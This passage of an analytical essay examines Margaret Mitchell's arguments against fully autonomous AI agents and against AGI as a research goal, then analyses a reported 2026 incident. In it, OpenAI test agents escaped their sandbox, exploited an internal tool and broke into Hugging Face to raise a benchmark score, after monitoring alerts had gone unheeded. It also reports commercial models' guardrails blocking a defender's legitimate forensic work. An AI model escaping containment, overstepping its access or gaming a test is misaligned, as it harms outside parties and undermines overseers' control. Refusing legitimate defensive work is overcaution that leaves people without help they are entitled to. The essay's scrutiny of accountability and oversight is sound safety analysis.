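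Mitchell and her colleagues took the argument to a wider audience in MIT Technology Review in March 2025. They warned of "a very serious misstep" and said that each increase in autonomy reduces human control, according to Fast Feed's summary, *Why handing over total control to AI agents would be a huge mistake*. They also favoured open-source agents to keep more human oversight. Open code lets outsiders inspect an agent's limits, but it also lets them remove those limits.

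### Does writing code mark the right line?

The line is defensible because developers who fix the functions an agent may use can examine each one and leave out those that are too dangerous. Once the agent writes its own functions, nobody has a complete list to examine. Model cards and the chart Mitchell recommended after the Gemini affair also depend on lists drawn up in advance, so neither works for a system that can give itself new abilities.

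But the dangers the paper describes begin before the fifth level. Errors can compound in any chain of steps, including those taken by a multi-step agent, the fourth level. In the appendix, Mitchell and colleagues say that at this level the risks of interaction "become impossible to predict or prevent" and that complex chains make validation impossible. It is hard to see how such a system could be one of the safer alternatives. A fixed function can also be very broad. An agent that controls a mouse and a web browser can do most of what its user can do online without writing any code.

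Some systems that seem fairly harmless also cross the line. A coding agent might run in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet connection and access to a few files, where it writes and runs a short program to sort a spreadsheet. The table puts any model that "creates & executes new code" at the top level, so this agent would be fully autonomous. The introduction adds "beyond predefined constraints", which would make it semi-autonomous for as long as the sandbox works. The second reading is much more sensible, but it makes the argument depend on whether the constraints work. An agent could then cross the line because of a fault in its sandbox, even though its developers never meant to build a fully autonomous system.

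The choice between these readings matters for Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, because its smolagents library lets developers build agents that write their actions as Python code, and supports running that code in a sandbox. Going by the table alone, Hugging Face was distributing a tool for building the kind of agent Mitchell said nobody should develop. Under the introduction's reading, smolagents is compatible with her position if developers use the sandbox and it is secure. The paper thanks Aymeric Roucher, who co-wrote the post introducing smolagents, for significant contributions, but does not discuss this possible conflict.

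Other work defines autonomy differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That would be false if writing and running code were enough to make an agent fully autonomous, since coding agents do both every day. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. On their scale, the same coding agent could sit at different levels depending on whether someone has to approve its programs before they run. This seems closer to Mitchell's concern about who can veto an agent's actions.

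Six researchers at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden reached a conclusion much like Mitchell's using a different argument. Their paper, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025), uses a three-level scale of autonomy from 1990. A system at the first level achieves objectives that people set, one at the second adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the third develops its own objectives. They call an AI system fully autonomous if it is at the third level and lacks responsible human oversight.

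An agent can be fully autonomous under one definition but not the other. One that writes a program because its user asked for it is fully autonomous by Mitchell's table, but not by Adewumi and colleagues' definition, because it is still pursuing someone else's objective. An agent that invented its own goals and pursued them with a fixed set of functions would be fully autonomous for Adewumi and colleagues but only semi-autonomous for Mitchell. Their definition better fits the fear that a machine will turn against people, and existential threat is the first of their 12 arguments. Mitchell's is easier to apply because a developer can see whether an agent runs new code, whereas people may disagree about whether it has its own objective. Neither definition's top level covers all the danger. Adewumi and colleagues say that autonomous weapons at their second level, without responsible oversight,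 would be enough for an existential threat. They also write that Mitchell's analysis "observed" risk increasing with autonomy, although the analysis consists of judgements rather than data.

The wording has confused sympathetic readers too. All Tech Is Human's write-up of a March 2025 interview, *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, presents the paper's definition of any AI agent as its definition of a fully autonomous one. On that reading, Mitchell would oppose agents in general.

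On the Hugging Face page for *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), readers posted critiques they had generated with DeepSeek R1 and Gemini. One objection was that all software runs within some constraints, so the phrase "beyond predefined constraints" does little to define full autonomy. A commenter replied to one of the posters that using a chatbot this way "makes exactly the paper's point", because the commentary was wrong but plausible enough for someone to trust it. This is a strong point about trust, but it does not answer the fair objection to the paper's definition.

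### Is there really "no clear benefit"?

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that they "find no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents". Yet their appendix lists several benefits of full autonomy, including complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on environmental problems. Perhaps they mean that semi-autonomous agents could provide the same benefits at less risk, but they do not compare the top two levels of autonomy on the same tasks, which they would have to do to show this.

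The answer probably depends on the task. A developer could write the missing function for the small airline once, and the travel agent would then need no new code. But an agent that has to clean up thousands of files in unfamiliar formats benefits from writing code, because nobody can prepare a function for each format in advance. Even so, it has no obvious need to do this outside a sandbox.

Driverless cars raise a different difficulty. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that they could not serve as taxis if passengers had to specify every action, and that a car about to crash has no time to consult a human controller. A car that drives itself without writing new code is not fully autonomous by the 2025 paper's definition, so the proposed ban would not cover it. But the example shows that people cannot always keep "some level of control" by approving each action. With a car, they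 have to exercise most of that control beforehand, by deciding where it may drive and when it must stop.

Human control can also fail. One of the chatbot critiques objected that people who supervise fast, complex systems get tired and make mistakes, and an override is useful only if someone notices the problem in time. Thomson Reuters' *When AI agents act* proposes matching autonomy to the stakes, so that routine work runs by itself while people control the most important decisions. Such a rule would cover the missile warnings, unlike a rule about writing code. But it requires someone to know beforehand which work is routine, and people will sometimes get that wrong if, as Mitchell argues, harmless steps can combine into a harmful result.

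## AGI, language models and the 2026 agent intrusion

### AGI as a research goal

Mitchell co-wrote another position paper in February 2025, the same month as the one on agents. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) argues that researchers should stop using AGI as the whole field's single goal. Its 16 authors included Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, so someone could take warnings of extinction seriously and also think AGI was a bad target.

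Their first complaint is that AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's public definition, from 2018, describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports from December 2024, its agreement with Microsoft counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could easily meet one definition and fail the other. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this an "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same word assume they share a goal and so never argue about which goal they want.

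They describe five more "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse. One is bad science. If researchers say a model has "imagination" because it can link an object to its visual setting, it is unclear what result would prove them wrong. Another is treating intelligence as a purely technical matter, although the word, like "health", carries a judgement about which abilities are worth having. A third is that researchers can adopt goals because of money or luck. They neglected deep learning for decades, and its revival in the 2010s owed a lot to the availability of suitable chips. The last trap is exclusion, since few universities can afford the computing power that AGI research needs, and the people whose lives AGI would supposedly transform have little say in it.

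The trap closest to Mitchell's earlier work is "generality debt". A team that promises a system for every purpose can put off deciding what the system is for. Its engineers then have trouble testing it under normal operating conditions, because nobody has defined them. A model card is hard to complete for the same reason, since it includes a list of intended uses.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to set specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. Computing power, for example, could go to a wider range of projects. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, though they point out that researchers have established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs.

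They also consider the objection that AGI just needs a better definition. They accept that some researchers have defined it carefully and can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they argue that people who adopt AGI usually do so because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They add that the word now has so much cultural weight that careful definitions can't control how people use it. Interested parties can attach utopian hopes or dystopian fears to it and ask for more power and resources. Mitchell made a similar complaint about the pause letter in 2023.

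The paper is better at showing that these problems exist than at showing that AGI makes them worse. It does not compare research aimed at AGI with other AI research. In a podcast conversation with his co-authors Mitchell and Eryk Salvaggio, Borhane Blili-Hamelin said that every problem in the section on bad science exists independently of AGI (transcript in Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*). A badly defined goal can still lead to a powerful system, and whether that system is dangerous depends on what it can do, however the goal is defined.

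In the same conversation Mitchell said that AGI functions "as a narrative for people to prioritize their own interests". As an example of a better goal, she pointed to assistive technology, which aims to help people without pursuing AGI. She also went further than the paper, telling Hendrix that under the pursuit of AGI "all of that rigorous science is abandoned". Blili-Hamelin, by contrast, said he had been surprised by how many accounts of AGI were thoughtful, a view that is easier to defend.

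Mitchell was even blunter in June 2025, when she told Melissa Heikkilä in a Financial Times interview that AGI is "just like vibes, vibes and snake oil, which can get you so far" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Ethics Pioneer Calls Artificial General Intelligence 'Just Vibes and Snake Oil'*). She began that sentence with "as for now", so she was describing how people use the term, not predicting that nobody will ever build such a system. She also warned of a "massive rift" between those who profit from AI and workers who lose income as their creative output goes into training data. In 2021, her five-year goal had been to give people a way to object to that use of their work.

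### Parrots and current systems

In March 2026 Mitchell returned to the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a Medium essay, *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. She does not apply the label to everything sold as AI. It was coined for language models, and a product built around one may also contain search tools, memory and programs that check its output. Mitchell objects to the argument that language models are intelligent because they produce fluent language and people associate fluent language with intelligence. She calls this "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name".

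She is right that the conclusion doesn't follow, and she and Gebru had warned about this mistake before Blake Lemoine decided that LaMDA was sentient. But many people who now reject the parrot label do so mainly because of what the systems can do, not how fluent they are.

The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) makes that case, replying to an article by the journalist Tyler Austin Harper rather than to Mitchell. The writer accepts that the label once fitted. Given the question "who was the president in 1880", a model trained only to predict text, such as the basic version of GPT-2, continues the sentence with invented political history instead of answering. Developers now train models further to follow instructions, then reward them for answers that people prefer. A current model asked to answer the same question in iambic pentameter will try, even though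 its training data probably contains few or no examples of that exchange.

One reader replied that the extra training only changes which words a model is likely to produce, so every language model still predicts the next word. That is true, but it doesn't explain what the model has to compute to predict well. Predicting the next line of a working program may take much more than copying common phrases.

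The writer also describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which found and installed GPT-2 on a laptop within five minutes. In another window, it was changing the code of a video game. When the game crashed, the agent found the screenshot of the error message, worked out the cause and fixed it. This is one person's experience with low stakes, and the reader who defended the parrot label said that a Claude model had left subtle bugs in a larger project and saved no time. Still, the agent got the game running again, and a critic who says it understood nothing about the game cannot predict from this that it will fail.

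Harder tests also count against using the label as a forecast. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes ExploitGym, a benchmark from May 2026 that tests whether agents can turn reported software flaws into working attacks. Its 898 tasks come from flaws in real software. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 120, while most of the other combinations of model and agent solved fewer than 15. The best result was under 18%, but agents get credit only for attacks that work, not for fluent writing.

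Salvaggio has reconsidered the phrase too. In Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, he writes that he is "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" when describing agentic systems. He prefers "stochastic flocks", and he took as support a diagram of Claude Code's agents posted by an Anthropic vice president. The new phrase still emphasizes probability but draws attention to how the parts of a system act together, which fits Mitchell's distinction between a language model and a larger system.

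### Code-running agents as ordinary products

Claude Code writes and runs new code, which the agents paper's table places at the highest level of autonomy. By 2026 a journalist could use it for a hobby while doing other work. It could also read files on the journalist's desktop, which is convenient when one of them shows an error message but could also expose bank details stored there.

Organisations were using groups of agents for much larger jobs. After the break-in described below, Hugging Face used agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 events and did in hours what it said would usually take days. OpenAI had about 1,200 agents exchanging messages during one set of tests. These examples show that a rule against building such agents would now mean withdrawing working products, though they don't show how many people use them. In early 2025, Mitchell and her colleagues could still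 write as if developers were deciding whether to build such agents.

Analyzing the log was a real example of work for which nobody can prepare every function in advance, but Hugging Face didn't need unrestricted agents to do it. It ran the analysis on its own infrastructure, so the attack data and the credentials in the log didn't go to an outside AI provider.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company Mitchell had joined in 2021. The test measured how well they could exploit vulnerable software, and OpenAI had turned off the model's usual guardrails for it, according to Willison. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and they took information from its systems that helped them score higher.

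*Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest sequence of dates, compiled mainly from OpenAI's disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | Events |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent posting on a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. It does not shut anything down. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Researchers trace it to the tests, where about 1,200 agents used an internal tool to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Staff advise that the run need not stop. |
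| 5–7 July | Another alert reveals that the internal tool has been compromised at administrator level. OpenAI makes partial fixes and resumes the tests on 7 July. |
| 10–13 July | 700 of the agents take part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who is behind it. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI confirms that its own models were involved and tells the public. |
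| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models, stops training and inference, and then finds one last version still running. |

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. It told users to replace their access tokens as a precaution and reported the break-in to law enforcement. Tampering could have affected many people, because more than 18 million use the platform to share over 3 million models, according to Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). In that September announcement, the chip company said it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion.

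While investigating, Hugging Face first sent the attack records to leading commercial models, but their guardrails unexpectedly blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. This gives some support to Mitchell's view that open systems can help people keep control. Willison thought the case showed how unequal access to models hurts defenders. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had an interest in telling the story, but it added that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

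### Loss of control or human decisions?

Many people saw the intrusion as the kind of accident safety researchers had predicted. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers called it the first real-world case of loss of control. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped from sandboxes before and that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Anthropic had disclosed a case of its own in April, in which a researcher received an email from a model that had gained unauthorised access. The July case was unusual because the agents attacked another company.

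Others thought the language of escape and rebellion was misleading. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," said Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Woodward said the agent had cheated, not gone rogue. Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that calling agents "rogue" or "misaligned" helps OpenAI avoid blame. They point out that managers set the goals and limits, deliberately loosened the rules for some of the work, and restarted the tests after a serious compromise. They see no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled the agents.

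The dates strongly support their argument about responsibility. OpenAI received its first warning 45 days before the intrusion began and resumed the tests three days before it. In July Booth had reported, citing the anonymous employee, that the evaluation system was not monitored by default. That is a poor excuse, because the later timeline shows that alerts did reach people who could have acted on them. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that the test environment was connected to a service for downloading software, so it was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect their critical systems from the internet.

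The agents attacked Hugging Face because it helped them do well on a test, as OpenAI had asked them to. Nobody had asked them to break into a company, and bad management doesn't explain why they did. Their behaviour is a small example of the pattern described by people who worry about instrumental convergence. One case can't show that capable systems will generally seek power, but it does show that an agent can do serious harm without a goal of its own. It is also a problem for The Argument's advice to predict Claude's behaviour by imagining a very smart, very motivated person, since very few such people would break into a company to improve a test score.

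If loss of control means that people can no longer direct, limit or stop a system, then OpenAI could no longer limit its agents but could still stop them. It was slow to do so, and was still finding something to switch off on 29 July. Hugging Face was in a worse position. It could fix its own systems and remove the intruders, but it could not turn off agents running on someone else's computers, and for days it did not know whose they were. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither excuses OpenAI, because a company is responsible for choosing to run something it may be unable to contain.

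Almost everything publicly known about the intrusion comes from the two companies and from a report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The report did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the compromise went. By November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were making inquiries. OpenAI had disclosed the incident voluntarily. According to Booth, state laws in California and New York require a report only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

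Nguyen and colleagues' argument resembles the one Mitchell and her co-authors made in 2023, when they blamed harms on the people and companies that deploy automated systems. The concern that agents can get past their limits resembles her 2025 argument. Hugging Face's disclosure gives the company's account and contains no statement from Mitchell, so it does not show whether she holds either view of the intrusion.

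### Would a ban on full autonomy have prevented it?

People who think OpenAI lost control have a good reason to want a ban. If more capable models keep finding ways out, better sandboxes will only delay the next escape, and the safest course is not to build agents that can write code to get around their limits. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Booth that companies should improve containment but also prepare for even the best practices not being good enough.

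People who blame OpenAI's decisions have more reason to favor other rules, such as a duty to stop a test after an unexplained alert, liability for damage to outsiders, and prompt disclosure. Those rules would also cover an agent with a fixed set of functions. A ban on fully autonomous agents would be easy to evade if the managers who restarted the tests could decide whether their agents qualified. But people who doubt that companies will heed warnings may want a ban for that reason.

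The paper describes full autonomy in two ways, and whether Mitchell's rule covered the test depends on which description is used. According to the table, the agents were fully autonomous from the start because they wrote and ran new code, so under the rule OpenAI should not have built them. Following the rule would have prevented the intrusion, but it would also have ruled out most tests of whether agents can attack software, including tests meant to find the danger before release. In 2024, Mitchell had asked the Senate for more experiments under controlled conditions.

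If the ban covers only agents that run code "beyond predefined constraints", as in the paper's introduction, the test was allowed when it began, because OpenAI had described the test environment as highly isolated. The agents became fully autonomous under that definition when they got around the limits. A ban that takes effect only once containment has failed can't prevent the failure, but it can still set a point at which the test must stop. The agents' forbidden internet access on 26 May was a clear sign that the constraints were not holding, and a rule requiring OpenAI to shut the agents down then would have ended the test more than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

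The paper's milder recommendations apply under both descriptions. Mitchell and her colleagues asked for reliable overrides and for ways to verify that an agent stays within its limits. OpenAI had an override and did not use it in time. It had no adequate proof that the limits would hold, and its staff could have questioned the sandbox's connection to a download service before the first agent ran.
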